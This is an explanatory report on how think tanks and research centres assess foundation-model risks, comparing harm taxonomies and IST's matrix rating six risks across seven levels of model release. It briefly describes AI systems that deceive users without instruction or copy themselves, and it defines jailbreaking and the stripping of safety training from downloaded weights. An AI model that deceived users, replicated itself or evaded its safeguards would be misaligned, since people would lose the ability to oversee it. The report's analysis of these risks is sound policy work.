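# How policy research organisations assess and propose to reduce the risks of foundation models

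## Foundation models and the organisations that study their risks

A foundation model is an AI model that one organisation trains on very broad data and that many others adapt to their own tasks. The best known are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but foundation models also produce images, write software and steer robots. Because hundreds of products can use the same model, a fault in it can affect people who have never heard of the company that trained it, and an ability that is harmless in one product may do damage in another. Since 2021, think tanks, university centres and organisations whose members include both companies and campaigners have published methods for assessing these risks and lists of measures to reduce them.

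### What a foundation model is

The term "foundation model" comes from Stanford University, where Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, defined it as any model "trained on broad data" that people can adapt to a wide range of further tasks. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it hides the fact that such a model is unfinished and someone still has to build on it. EU lawmakers chose "general-purpose" anyway. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, treat the two terms as equivalent and note only that the EU's AI Act leaves out models used for research.

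An older kind of AI model does one job. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What is a foundation model?* (2023) gives the example of a bank's model for predicting which borrowers will default, which could not also serve as a chatbot for the bank's customers. The line between such models and foundation models is blurry. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on rules for the most capable models, suggests treating training data as "broad" if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks, which would include a crawl of the web but not a set of weather records. The paper does not find this or any other wording fully satisfactory for a regulator. Chat models such as ChatGPT qualify as foundation models on any reading. Models trained on, say, biological sequences are harder to classify because they are narrow by design, but *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value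 Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) still counts them among the state-of-the-art models that need safeguards.

Training starts from raw text, images or other data, much of it from the web. The developer (the organisation that trains the model) hides a piece of the data and has the model predict it. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, learned by filling in missing words, while the GPT models learned by predicting the next word. Nobody has to label the data by hand, so the training set can contain billions of words. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. After training, the weights are in practice the model, and anyone who has them can run it and change it.

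Foundation models gained unexpected abilities as they grew. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion weights against GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and it could pick up a new task from a written description alone. OpenAI had neither trained it for this nor expected it. Bommasani and colleagues call such effects emergence. They worry about emergence combined with homogenisation, their term for the dependence of very many products on very few models, because the combination spreads abilities that nobody designed across a whole industry. Some of the surprise may come from how researchers measure abilities. Barrett and colleagues accept that certain abilities would have shown up earlier, in smaller models, if researchers had used different metrics, and they take this as a reason to test small versions before building large ones.

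Few products use the model as it is after this first training. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller and more specialised dataset, that changes the model's behaviour. A developer may fine-tune a model so that it answers politely and refuses dangerous requests, and someone else who holds the weights may fine-tune it again so that it stops refusing. Product builders also write standing instructions for the model and put filters around it, neither of which changes the weights. A claim central to the Stanford report is that every product inherits the flaws of the model beneath it, but whether those flaws hurt anyone depends partly on what others change or add. The report itself accepts that a model capable of producing toxic text might be tolerable if the people downstream take proper precautions.

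### From developer to user

A developer has two main ways to let others use its model. The first is access through an API (application programming interface), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the customer's product sends it text and gets text back. The developer can set conditions for entry, keep logs, look for patterns of misuse and close an account. The second is to publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model, whether or not the training data and code come with it. *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023) describes API access as a continuing interaction between developer and customer, and open release as a one-off. Once a customer has downloaded the weights, the developer cannot shut off access to them. The customer can also examine and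 alter the model directly, provided it can pay for the computing power.

In practice, more than two parties are involved. The value chain, which some authors call the supply chain, is the sequence of organisations between a model's training and its use. Srikumar and colleagues mapped it for open-weight models after a workshop in April 2024. The table below follows their map and adds the EU's term "deployer" for an organisation that uses a model or a product built on one.

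| Actor | What it does | Examples from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and cloud providers | Supply chips and data centres | Nvidia, Amazon Web Services |
| Data providers | Supply the datasets for training | Common Crawl, LAION |
| Developers | Train the model and decide how to release it | Meta (Llama 3), Mistral |
| Hosting services | Offer models for download, and sometimes run them | Hugging Face, Civitai |
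| Adapters | Fine-tune a released model or fit it to other hardware | Meditron (Llama for medicine) |
| Application developers | Build the model into a product | Midjourney |
| Distribution platforms | Carry the products and what people make with them | Apple's App Store, YouTube |
| Deployers and users | Put the product to work | Finance companies, patients |

Outside evaluators and auditors work at several of these stages. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that the process is less orderly in practice, since fine-tuning may happen several times or not at all, and one company may fill many of the roles. A firm that keeps its model closed and sells its own chatbot is developer, host, application developer and distributor at once. This makes it easier to say who is responsible, but it also concentrates control and lets outsiders see less.

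### A chatbot in a bank

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to answer its customers' questions. It could build the system in-house, rely on another company's API, or have a supplier build or fine-tune one. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) sets out these patterns. Say the bank hires a software firm. The firm connects to a developer's model through an API, writes instructions for it, gives it access to the bank's product terms and account records, and adds a filter on the answers.

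The developer trained the model on general text, not for a bank. It can test whether the model tends to invent facts, but not whether it will misstate this bank's overdraft fee, what it will write to a customer who mentions suicide in a question about debt, or whether a fraudster can get it to disclose another person's balance. Those outcomes depend on documents, connections and customers that were absent when the developer ran its tests. The bank is also one of many clients. By early 2023 other firms had built GPT-3 into more than 600 applications with over 100 intended purposes, according to a count that Küspert and colleagues take from OpenAI. The API lets the developer watch the traffic, but only once customers are using the chatbot, and the developer cannot tell from it what a customer did with a wrong answer.

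A bank that uses a foundation model through an API knows its customers and the rules it must follow, and it can test the system on thousands of questions before launch. But it has no access to the weights, it may know little about the training data, and the developer may limit how far it can evaluate or retrain the model. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2022) warned that API access leads companies to sell systems they "cannot fully observe, let alone control", and advised the EU to discourage such access in high-risk uses.

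An open-weight model would give the bank only limited help. The bank could inspect the weights and run any test it liked, but weights are hard to interpret, and the training data might still be secret. Meanwhile, the developer would lose the usage logs and the ability to cut off an abuser. Under either form of release, no one can see both the inside of the model and all of its use, unless one company handles every stage. Srikumar and colleagues add that in a long chain of actors, some responsibilities tend to end up with no one, especially when developers give downstream actors poor documentation.

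### What "risk" means

The frameworks use the word "risk" more strictly than ordinary speech, where it means anything that might go wrong. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a "composite" of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. If a bank's chatbot makes a £5 mistake in one conversation out of a hundred, the expected loss is 5p per conversation. If it makes a £50,000 mistake in one conversation out of a million, the expected loss is again 5p. The bank may reasonably fear the second mistake more, and the definition allows this because a composite need not be a plain product.

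The likelihood and severity of harm are both hard to estimate for a foundation model. Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford note that it is easier to reason about a particular system with particular users than about a model that could be built into many unforeseen systems. The bank can at least count conversations. The developer would have to add up the likelihood and severity of harm across uses that do not exist yet, and could not treat those harms as independent, because a fault in a shared model may affect many banks at once. As a partial substitute, Bommasani and colleagues propose that developers measure the model on a representative set of likely tasks and publish the results, much as makers of metals and plastics issue data sheets.

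Work on risk involves three activities that are easily confused. *Identifying harms* means listing what could go wrong. A bank's chatbot, for example, could give bad advice, leak account details or help fraudsters. *Judging how large the risk is* means estimating how often each of these would happen and how bad it would be. *Reducing the risk* means changing something, such as cutting off the chatbot's access to balances or passing distressed customers to a member of staff. Only the second activity produces an estimate of how much risk there is, before or after a safeguard is added. Many published documents cover harms and safeguards well but contain little on the size of the risk, where evidence is hardest to get.

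Several of these organisations build on two general texts. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary US government guide from 2023 (NIST, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, slides). It divides the work into four functions: "govern" (setting policies and responsibilities), "map" (finding the risks in their context), "measure" (assessing them) and "manage" (deciding what to do about them). ISO/IEC 23894, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2023), is guidance on how organisations that make or use AI can bring its risks into their ordinary risk management. Both texts cover all kinds of AI, so anyone concerned with foundation models has to add what is specific to those models. NIST is now revising its framework.

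### Who does the work

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, studies how wider access to foundation models affects risk. The main product of this work is a matrix that rates risks by how openly a developer releases a model. IST collected its material in informal working sessions with people from leading AI companies, universities and other think tanks, some of whom it could not name. *Announcing New Philanthropic Support for IST’s AI Foundation Model Access Initiative* (2024) names the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US philanthropy, as the funder of the work. According to IST's *AI foundation models* page, the foundation renewed its support in March 2025, and IST has since added a survey of national security professionals on the future of AI.

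Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute. It works through meetings, workshops and public comment, and its best-known product in this field is guidance for developers. Six technology companies provided its initial funding. Companies supplied 53% of its revenue and philanthropy 47%, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* sets out rules meant to keep that money from influencing results. Companies may not earmark their main contributions, they hold only half the seats on the board, and directors do not decide what a project concludes. But the board approves the overall research strategy, so the rules do more to prevent a company from changing a finding than to prevent companies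 from influencing which questions are studied.

Three of the organisations began inside universities. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley, founded in 2015 with money from the Hewlett Foundation, publishes the profile by Barrett and colleagues, which adapts the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894 to foundation models. Barrett and colleagues circulated drafts among developers, civil society, academics and officials. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models grew out of an informal group that met from March 2021, and more than 100 people helped write its first report. It is part of the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI and works as an academic laboratory, publishing papers and public benchmarks. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) started at Oxford and is now an independent non-profit. It is funded mainly by philanthropic grants and publishes policy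 research, often with outside co-authors.

The Ada Lovelace Institute in London, which the Nuffield Foundation set up in 2018, gives more attention than most organisations to the people affected by AI. Its *Evaluation of foundation models* describes a project on testing that combined a literature review with interviews with developers. RAND is a much larger American non-profit that does much of its research under contract to the US government, and its work on AI draws on long experience with weapons and national security. SaferAI, a small non-profit in Paris, grades developers on their risk management and builds numerical models of particular risks.

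These organisations draw on some of the same people. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's head of policy in 2023, contributed to IST's report on access and sat on Partnership on AI's working group for its guidance. Partnership on AI (2023) also consulted people from GovAI, the Berkeley centre, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for that guidance. Barrett and colleagues base their recommendations partly on what leading developers already do. Such contact keeps the advice practicable. But when several frameworks recommend the same measure, their agreement is weaker evidence for it than if they had been developed independently, because some of the same people may have contributed to each.

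These organisations publish advice. Partnership on AI offers its guidance for voluntary action, and the Berkeley paper describes its guidance as "soft law", meaning norms that developers have reasons to follow and that regulators may borrow in binding rules. Developers can ignore any of this advice without penalty until a regulator or a contract makes it binding.

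## Which harms the frameworks count

Every method for assessing a foundation model starts from a list of possible harms. These lists differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests, and a harm that nobody lists is unlikely to be tested for or guarded against later. One of the shortest lists is IST's, which has six categories and was made for its study of access.

### IST's six categories

Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, drew the categories from IST's working sessions and research, a survey and interviews.

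*Fueling a race to the bottom* means that competition pushes developers to release models quickly and cut corners on safety, security and ethics. A lab might skip a round of security tests because a rival is about to launch. *Malicious use* is the deliberate use of a model to harm individuals, groups or society, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write messages to elderly people. *Capability overhang* is IST's name for abilities that a model's developer did not foresee. In December 2022, for example, a user got ChatGPT to imitate an entire computer inside the chat window. The term is close to what the Stanford report calls emergence, but it also covers abilities that users bring out through new prompting methods or fine-tuning.

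*Compliance failure* happens when developers or users ignore the technical safeguards, terms of use or laws that are supposed to control a model. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and the weights leaked online a week after Meta began taking requests. *Taking the human out of the loop* covers models that act without anyone checking their decisions, deceive users without instructions to do so, or improve or copy themselves. Brammer's examples include Gorilla, a version of LLaMA that researchers at UC Berkeley fine-tuned to operate other software through APIs with no person involved. *Reinforcing bias* happens when flawed design or biased training data entrenches existing prejudice and economic inequality. For example, a bank's chatbot might give some groups of customers worse answers because of its underlying model.

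These categories differ in kind. Bias is a harm, and malicious use is a group of harms with a common motive. A race between developers is a cause of harm. An overhang is a gap in the developer's knowledge of what a model can do, and the undiscovered ability may be harmless or even welcome. Compliance failure is a failure to control the model, and it hurts people only if the broken rule was protecting them.

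Suppose that competition leads a lab to shorten its tests, the tests miss the model's ability to imitate voices, and a customer breaks the terms of use by using the model to rob a pensioner. That one theft belongs in four of the six categories, so the six cannot be added together to get a total. Brammer recognises part of the problem, since she makes the danger of an overhang depend on whether it contributes to other risks, such as malicious use.

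She also records where each risk begins. Upstream risks come from the developer's choices, and downstream risks from what users do with the model. She places the race, overhang and bias upstream, malicious use downstream, and compliance failure and the loss of human oversight in both. The sorting is not very stable. Six months later, IST's next report, *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (Kangeter, 2024), gave the loss of human oversight as an example of a downstream risk.

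The evidence behind the categories is uneven too. Brammer calls the implications of overhang "highly speculative". She knew of no study that had identified a loss of human oversight, so IST's working group relied on its own judgement to rate that risk at different levels of access. Her assessment dates from December 2023 and does not cover the more autonomous systems that came later.

### Five forms of malicious use

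Kangeter examines only one of the six categories, malicious use. He takes five forms of it from the earlier report and, for each, describes the practice before AI, the cases so far and how it might develop. His cases end in May 2024, so they don't show what current models can do.

*Fraud and other crime* has the clearest victims. In a case reported in early 2024, a finance worker at a multinational firm paid $25 million after a video call in which criminals used deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of a person) to pose as the company's chief financial officer. In 2019, a cloned voice on the telephone cost a British company $240,000. Kangeter's statistics are weaker than his cases. SlashNext, a security company, reported a 1,265% rise in phishing emails since the last quarter of 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared. Kangeter treats this as a surge in AI-generated phishing, but the count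 does not show how many of the emails a model wrote.

*The undermining of social cohesion and democratic processes* means targeted disinformation, especially around elections. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary. In Slovakia, fake recordings portrayed a liberal candidate discussing how to rig the election. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that groups in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models to write social media comments and invent biographies for fake accounts, though they struggled to attract genuine engagement. These cases show that people try to manipulate voters with AI, but Kangeter offers no evidence that any attempt changed a result.

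*Human rights abuses*, in IST's sense, are acts of repression by authoritarian states. The main example is China's network of facial recognition cameras, which the authorities have used against the Uyghur minority. Kangeter also includes American police software intended to predict crime. *The Markup*, a news outlet, checked 23,631 predictions by one such product and found that fewer than one in 200 were accurate. This example is an odd fit for a category about deliberate harm, because the danger comes from the software not working.

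*Disruption of critical infrastructure* covers attacks on power, water, transport and communications. Kangeter describes several attacks, including one in which hackers linked to Iran disabled equipment at American water facilities, but he does not connect AI with any that did physical or operational damage. He does describe groups using AI in their preparations. A Russian military intelligence group used it to research satellite and radar technology, and a North Korean group used it to draft deceptive emails to experts. *State conflict* covers hostile governments' use of AI in weapons, espionage and propaganda. A United Nations report described a Turkish-made drone that hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 without human intervention, which Kangeter says was probably the first such case.

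Much of this evidence concerns systems closer to older, single-purpose AI than to foundation models, such as facial recognition, crime prediction and a drone's targeting software. The cases show what people with bad intentions want from AI, so they support the list of five as a list of motives. They are much weaker evidence that releasing a general-purpose model will cause these harms.

The five forms also overlap in method. A message that tricks an employee into giving up a password may serve a thief, a saboteur or a foreign intelligence service, and a developer who sees the request for it often cannot tell which. The categories help in deciding who needs protection, but a filter or monitoring system has to work from the message itself.

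### What longer lists add

Partnership on AI covers a wider range of harms. Its 2023 risk map, in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, lists 16 items under three headings: malicious uses, societal risks and other risks. The map also separates model risks, which come from the model itself, from application risks, which arise when others build on it. It also distinguishes known risks, for which there is evidence or experience, from speculative ones, which nobody has yet observed repeatedly or studied thoroughly.

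Barrett and colleagues at Berkeley select harms by severity. Besides a general list of foreseeable impacts, they name six factors that can make harm significant, severe or catastrophic. Two of these contain the word "correlated", because products built on one model share its faults. If one firm's biased hiring tool rejects an applicant, other firms' tools built on the same model may do so too.

The widest list is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that compiles other people's lists. The reviewers searched an academic index and seven preprint servers in April 2024. Together with references and expert suggestions, this produced 17,288 records. They screened 7,945, using software that learned from their choices, and stopped when the software indicated that further relevant records were unlikely.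 They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. They added another 31 from expert recommendations received up to December 2025.

The March 2026 version of the AI Risk Repository contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The *Repository Update* (2025) had put the total at over 1,600 from 65. Each entry is a category or subcategory taken from one document, so the same danger can be counted many times in different words. The reviewers left out documents that were not in English or that covered only a single sector or kind of harm, which excludes some of the most detailed work on discrimination and weapons.

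Slattery and colleagues classify the entries in two ways. Their causal taxonomy records who or what causes the harm (a human, an AI system, or something mixed or unclear), whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. AI systems account for 42% of the classified risks and human decisions for 38%. Intentional and unintentional outcomes account for 35% each. Most of the risks (62%) arise after deployment, and 13% arise before it. The remaining risks in each category are mixed or unspecified.

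The domain taxonomy sorts the entries by type of hazard or harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. It partly separates the causes and harms that IST puts side by side, but it lists "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure", which are both causes, as subdomains of socioeconomic and environmental harm. The table uses the seven domains as its rows.

| Domain | Brammer (IST) | Partnership on AI | Barrett and colleagues, severe-harm factors | Slattery and colleagues, subdomains |
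|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Reinforcing bias | Bias; toxicity and hate speech | Correlated bias and discrimination | Unfair treatment; toxic content; unequal performance |
| Privacy and security | Not a category | Data privacy; data and model vulnerabilities | Not among the six | Leaks of personal data; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | Only as deliberate disinformation | Hallucination (invented facts) | Damage to societal trust or democratic processes | False information; loss of shared reality |
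| Malicious use | Malicious use, in five forms | Fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance, sexual images without consent, help with bioweapons | High-impact misuse, such as cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Influence at scale; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud |
| Human-computer interaction | Not a category | Treating AI as human; overreliance | Harmful manipulation or deception | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
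| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Race to the bottom; inequality, as part of bias | Labour impacts; treatment of data workers; environment | Not among the six | Concentration of power; inequality; devalued work; races; weak governance; environment |
| AI system failures | Capability overhang; human out of the loop | Model robustness | Correlated failures; loss of understanding and control | Misaligned goals; dangerous capabilities; unreliability; opacity; AI welfare; interacting agents |

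A harm missing from the table may still be covered in the work. Barrett and colleagues cover environmental impacts and privacy elsewhere in their profile, and its 2025 edition covers labour-market disruption in more detail. Partnership on AI warns that its map is incomplete. Two omissions are still notable. Partnership on AI's map had no entry for loss of control, although it was drawn up for developers of the most capable models. IST's six categories had no entry for a chatbot's unintended errors, which are probably the failure most users encounter first.

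Frameworks can use similar labels for different harms. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which in one framework means that a model should not leak its training data and in another means freedom from government surveillance. On average, a framework covers only eight of the 24 subdomains. The welfare of AI systems appears in 3% of frameworks, and the risks of many AI agents interacting appear in 7%.

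These percentages measure attention, which may be misplaced. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, and they have not tested whether outsiders would sort the same entries the same way. The repository works well as a checklist for finding risks that an assessment has left out, but it cannot rank risks.

### Catastrophic or present harms first

The organisations in this field argue mostly about which harms should take priority. More than three-quarters of the documents in the repository discuss failures of AI systems, and more than three-quarters discuss socioeconomic and environmental harm, so more than half must discuss both. Organisations that agree both harms matter can still disagree about which to research, test for or legislate against first.

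Some researchers start with misuse that could kill large numbers of people and with AI systems that escape human control. *Frontier AI Regulation* takes this approach, focusing on models capable enough to endanger public safety, and the EU code's list of systemic risks has a similar emphasis. Others, including many researchers on fairness and labour, start with harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination, poor working conditions and the concentration of power in a few companies.

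The argument for starting with catastrophic harms is that they are severe and cannot be undone. A bank can compensate a customer and a regulator can fine an employer, but nobody can reverse a pandemic. Brammer similarly argues that open access may create whole categories of risk "that cannot be rolled back". On this view, it is a mistake to wait for evidence that a speculative risk is real, because that evidence might come only from the disaster itself.

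Those who start with present harms reply that, under this reasoning, almost any imagined disaster can outweigh a real injury if it is large enough, and that estimates of likelihood are poor. Partnership on AI accepts that speculative risks are harder to quantify and mitigate, so money spent on them may achieve less. Victims of present harms can describe what happened, and others can check the remedies. Some critics add that talk of future disasters benefits developers by making their products sound immensely powerful and drawing attention away from what they owe people now.

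The charge about motives is the weakest part of this reply. A danger can be real even if a company gains from talking about it, and some measures against catastrophe, such as outside testing and limits on release, are costly to developers. The point about evidence is much stronger. It requires anyone who wants to prioritise a catastrophic risk to show how a particular model could plausibly lead to the harm, and to test for signs of it.

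Those who focus on present harms must also show that these harms are large enough to compete for attention, and often they can. Suppose a single model screens job applicants for many employers and wrongly rejects one in 200. Over 20 million applicants, that comes to 100,000 people, although no single rejection would make the news. Barrett and colleagues similarly argue that harms to individuals can become severe or catastrophic when they accumulate or occur together. They add that the effects of a catastrophe often fall hardest on disadvantaged people, so preventing one is also part of fairness.

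This is the best attempt in these frameworks to bring the two sides together, and it shows that their aims are compatible. But it does not tell a developer with a month of testing time whether to spend it on bioweapons or on biased answers. The NIST framework does not rank them either. In a passage that Barrett and colleagues quote, it says development and deployment should stop both where severe harms are already occurring and where catastrophic risks are present. Anyone ranking these harms has to estimate their likelihood and severity, or admit that the ranking reflects a judgement about whose losses matter most.

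The division by time is also less clear than the dispute implies. Slattery and colleagues warn that focusing on what happens after deployment may hide risks that arise during development, and both camps have reasons to examine that stage. Data workers can be mistreated before a model is released, and a dangerous model can be stolen or cause an accident while it is still being tested.

### How the list decides the safeguards

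The safeguards that look necessary depend closely on which harms a framework counts. Kangeter chose measures against malicious use alone. They include removing suspicious material from training data, attacking the model in tests, watching deployed models for misuse, prosecuting offenders under existing law and giving the public a way to report fraud. He notes that several would also help with other risks. But none of the measures would lead a developer to measure its electricity use or ask how many call-centre workers its model may replace, because those harms need no malicious actor.

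Partnership on AI counted societal harms, so its 22 guidelines include some that ask developers to source labour responsibly, including for data labelling and output checking, and to measure and disclose environmental impacts and severe risks to the labour market. The guidance also asks developers to examine their models' effects on human rights. IST's list includes human rights too, but as abuses by authoritarian states, which suggests keeping the technology from certain governments more than examining the developer's own conduct.

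IST's list mixes causes with harms, which is partly justified because listing a cause, such as a race between developers, can point to a remedy. No single developer can end a race by testing its model more carefully, since it may lose customers to a rival during the extra weeks. The remedy has to bind competitors together, as a common standard or a law would, and a list of only injuries to users would be less likely to lead anyone to it. Barrett and colleagues hope that widely shared norms will let developers compete without giving up safe practices.

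Some safeguards reduce one harm and increase another. A developer that keeps its weights private can cut off users who commit fraud or try to build weapons, but outsiders then find it harder to detect bias, and a few firms keep control over a powerful technology. IST's six categories include fraud and bias but not concentration of control. Brammer discusses monopoly only when weighing the benefits of openness, and replies that controlled access and regulation can also prevent it. Counting concentrated power as a harm alongside misuse might change a framework's conclusions about when a developer should publish its weights.

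## Rating risk by how openly a model is released

To see how a model's risks change as its developer gives outsiders more access to it, IST rated each of its six risk categories at seven levels of access. Brammer published the ratings in December 2023 as a coloured matrix. The matrix quickly shows where IST's experts saw danger, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a particular developer should release a particular model.

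### Seven levels of access

IST built on an earlier scale from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which sorted AI systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels: fully closed, released in stages, available through a chat window or similar page, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, did not rate risk. She described a trade-off in which outsiders can audit and study an open system more easily, but its developer has less control over misuse. Closed systems leave power with the few companies rich enough to build them.

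Brammer kept the gradient of access, a scale of release options from fully closed to fully open, but changed its levels. She left out staged release, combined chat windows and simple APIs into one level, added a level for publishing a technical paper, and split API access and downloading into two levels each.

| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Fully closed | Nothing, and perhaps no news that the model exists | Everything |
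| 1. Paper publication | A technical paper, sometimes with details of training | The model, but not what readers do with the paper |
| 2. Query API | Answers from a model on the developer's servers | Filters, usage limits, logs and the power to end access |
| 3. Modular API | Answers, plus some components or information about training | The same as at level 2, though reverse engineering is easier |
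| 4. Gated download | A copy of the model, after registration or an application | Who receives the first copies |
| 5. Non-gated download | A copy of the model, with no checks | Which components to hold back, such as training data |
| 6. Fully open | Every component | Nothing |

Brammer cites DeepMind's language model Gopher as an example of level 0 and Meta's OPT-175B as her example of level 4. She puts BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than 1,000 researchers built together, at level 6.

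Brammer calls the scale "necessarily reductive", and some common arrangements do not fit it. At level 3 the developer lets researchers study parts of a model but not fine-tune it. Solaiman points out that developers can offer fine-tuning through an API, but Brammer's scale has no level for that. It also has no level for a model that anyone can download without registering but only under a restrictive licence, because Brammer defines level 5 as having no terms of use. The scale also leaves out the timing of releases. OpenAI released larger and larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months in 2019 so that it could look for misuse in between. Solaiman treats this as a separate type of release, while Brammer mentions it under modular API access, where it does not really belong.

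### How IST arrived at the ratings

IST spent six months on the project and based the ratings on the same working sessions, survey, interviews and research as the categories. The working group then revised the matrix through many rounds of debate. Where Brammer found no answer in the literature, she relied on the group's judgement and marked where she had done so.

The matrix has five colours, from "relatively low risk" to "relatively high risk". Brammer does not define them, so a reader cannot tell how many more frauds, or how much worse ones, would move a rating from medium to medium-high. The ratings are therefore informed judgements, and another group might have drawn the lines elsewhere. In the table, L stands for low, LM for low-medium, M for medium, MH for medium-high and H for high.

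| Risk | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | L | M | L | M | MH | H | H | Upstream |
| Malicious use | L | L | LM | M | MH | MH | H | Downstream |
| Capability overhang | L | LM | L | L | MH | MH | H | Upstream |
| Compliance failure | L | L | L | L | M | MH | H | Both |
| Human out of the loop | L | L | L | L | M | MH | H | Both |
| Reinforcing bias | MH | L | H | MH | M | M | M | Upstream |

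### The reasoning behind the rows

Brammer rates the risk of a **race to the bottom** as low for a closed model or a query API, because rivals learn little from either. She rates it medium for a technical paper, which may show rivals where they could save effort, and for modular access, which may let them work out components that the developer kept back. Once a model is available for download, every competitor has to beat it, and some may skip safety work to do so. She therefore rates the risk high at levels 5 and 6, but medium-high at level 4, where gating can keep the model away from competitors.

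These ratings depend on Brammer's assumption that the winner takes all, so that one model's gain in market share is a loss for the others. If several developers can prosper at once, or if a good free model makes first place less profitable, a release may not push other developers to move faster. The low ratings for closed models are also hard to reconcile with her account of 2023. She describes an all-out race among the leading labs, and notes that they mostly offered their models through products and APIs, the levels of access where she rates this risk as low.

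The risk of malicious use is low at levels 0 and 1 because few criminals could build a powerful model themselves or reconstruct one from a paper. With a query API, users can try jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. Modular access gives them more insight into the model, and a download gives them the model itself. Brammer thinks gating a download helps the developer trace people but doesn't prevent enough misuse to justify a lower risk rating than an open download.

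The last step, from medium-high to high, is harder to justify, because anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can remove its safety training at level 4 as well as at level 6. Full openness adds the training data and code. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that releasing these can make it easier to retrain a model for harmful purposes, which gives the higher rating some support.

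In assessing capability overhang, Brammer considers how likely a surprising ability is to appear, whether it could lead to other harms, and whether the developer would find it and deal with it first. The risk is low when the model is offered through an API, because the developer can monitor its use and withdraw it. Publishing a paper gets a slightly higher rating because the developer cannot control how readers use the information. If people can download the model, they can fine-tune it and pool their efforts, and the developer may never learn what they discover.

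The working group also believed that outsiders make most discoveries of this kind, after a model has left the lab. So a low rating at level 0 means at most that few people are in a position to exploit an ability nobody has noticed, not that the developer knows everything its model can do.

**Compliance failure.** The rating stays low through level 3 because the model remains on the developer's servers, where the developer can enforce its own rules. It rises to medium at level 4, medium-high at level 5 and high at level 6. Özcan and colleagues give the example of researchers in China who allegedly used downloaded copies of Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, although the licence forbade it. Users can still break the rules of a model with a low rating, but the developer may be able to detect them. Kangeter reported that OpenAI found state-linked propaganda groups among the users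 of its own models in 2024.

**Human out of the loop.** Brammer thinks this risk depends mainly on what the developer designs the model to do. Access also matters because someone with a copy of the model can remove its safeguards or fine-tune it to act on its own. The ratings in this row rest entirely on the working group's judgement. They match the ratings for compliance failure at all seven levels, and the reasoning is nearly the same because both rows track the developer's loss of control over its model. Treating the two rows as separate warnings probably counts much of the same concern twice.

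The **reinforcing bias** row is the only one that peaks in the middle. A closed model is rated medium-high because it can carry hidden bias into the products built on it. A query API is rated worst because it spreads the same bias to very many people, and Brammer mentions reports that ChatGPT had millions of users. Modular access has fewer and more expert users, who may spot the bias. Downloadable models have fewer users still and let them look deeper, but if the developer publishes a corrected version, some people will keep using the old one. Brammer thinks that at level 6 this problem largely cancels the benefit of greater transparency.

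The low risk rating for a technical paper is odd. A paper may describe a model's biases honestly, but if the model is running inside the company's products, those biases still reach customers. A developer can publish a paper alongside any other level of release, so it does not really belong between "fully closed" and "query API".

### Upstream and downstream

Brammer labels risks as upstream or downstream because the source of a risk affects who should act. She thinks upstream risks usually build up because a lab fails to do something, such as enforce a safety mechanism, and downstream risks because a user does something, such as fine-tune a model for fraud. Her ratings also take into account the resources of labs and users, because the leading labs have more money and expertise than most users, including organised criminals.

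The labels fit some rows loosely. She calls capability overhang an upstream risk, yet its rating rises with access mainly because users experiment, fine-tune and share results. A flaw that came entirely from training would be the same at every level of access, but the level would affect how many people encounter it, who can investigate it and who can make it worse.

Kangeter makes the labels more useful by separating the source of a risk from the place where someone can reduce it. Malicious use is a downstream risk, but a developer can act upstream by removing dangerous material from the training data. Acting upstream matters more as access widens, because a developer can hardly enforce limits on use once people have their own copies, but it can collect data carefully however openly it plans to release the model. Members of IST's working group also thought that attention to upstream risks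 might help clarify which harms a developer should have foreseen, and so what it could be legally required to do.

Relabelling a risk, as IST did with the loss of human oversight between its two reports, can therefore change the remedy. Someone who followed only the later report, which calls that risk downstream, might focus on restricting users and pay too little attention to how much freedom the developer gave the model.

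### From an API to a download

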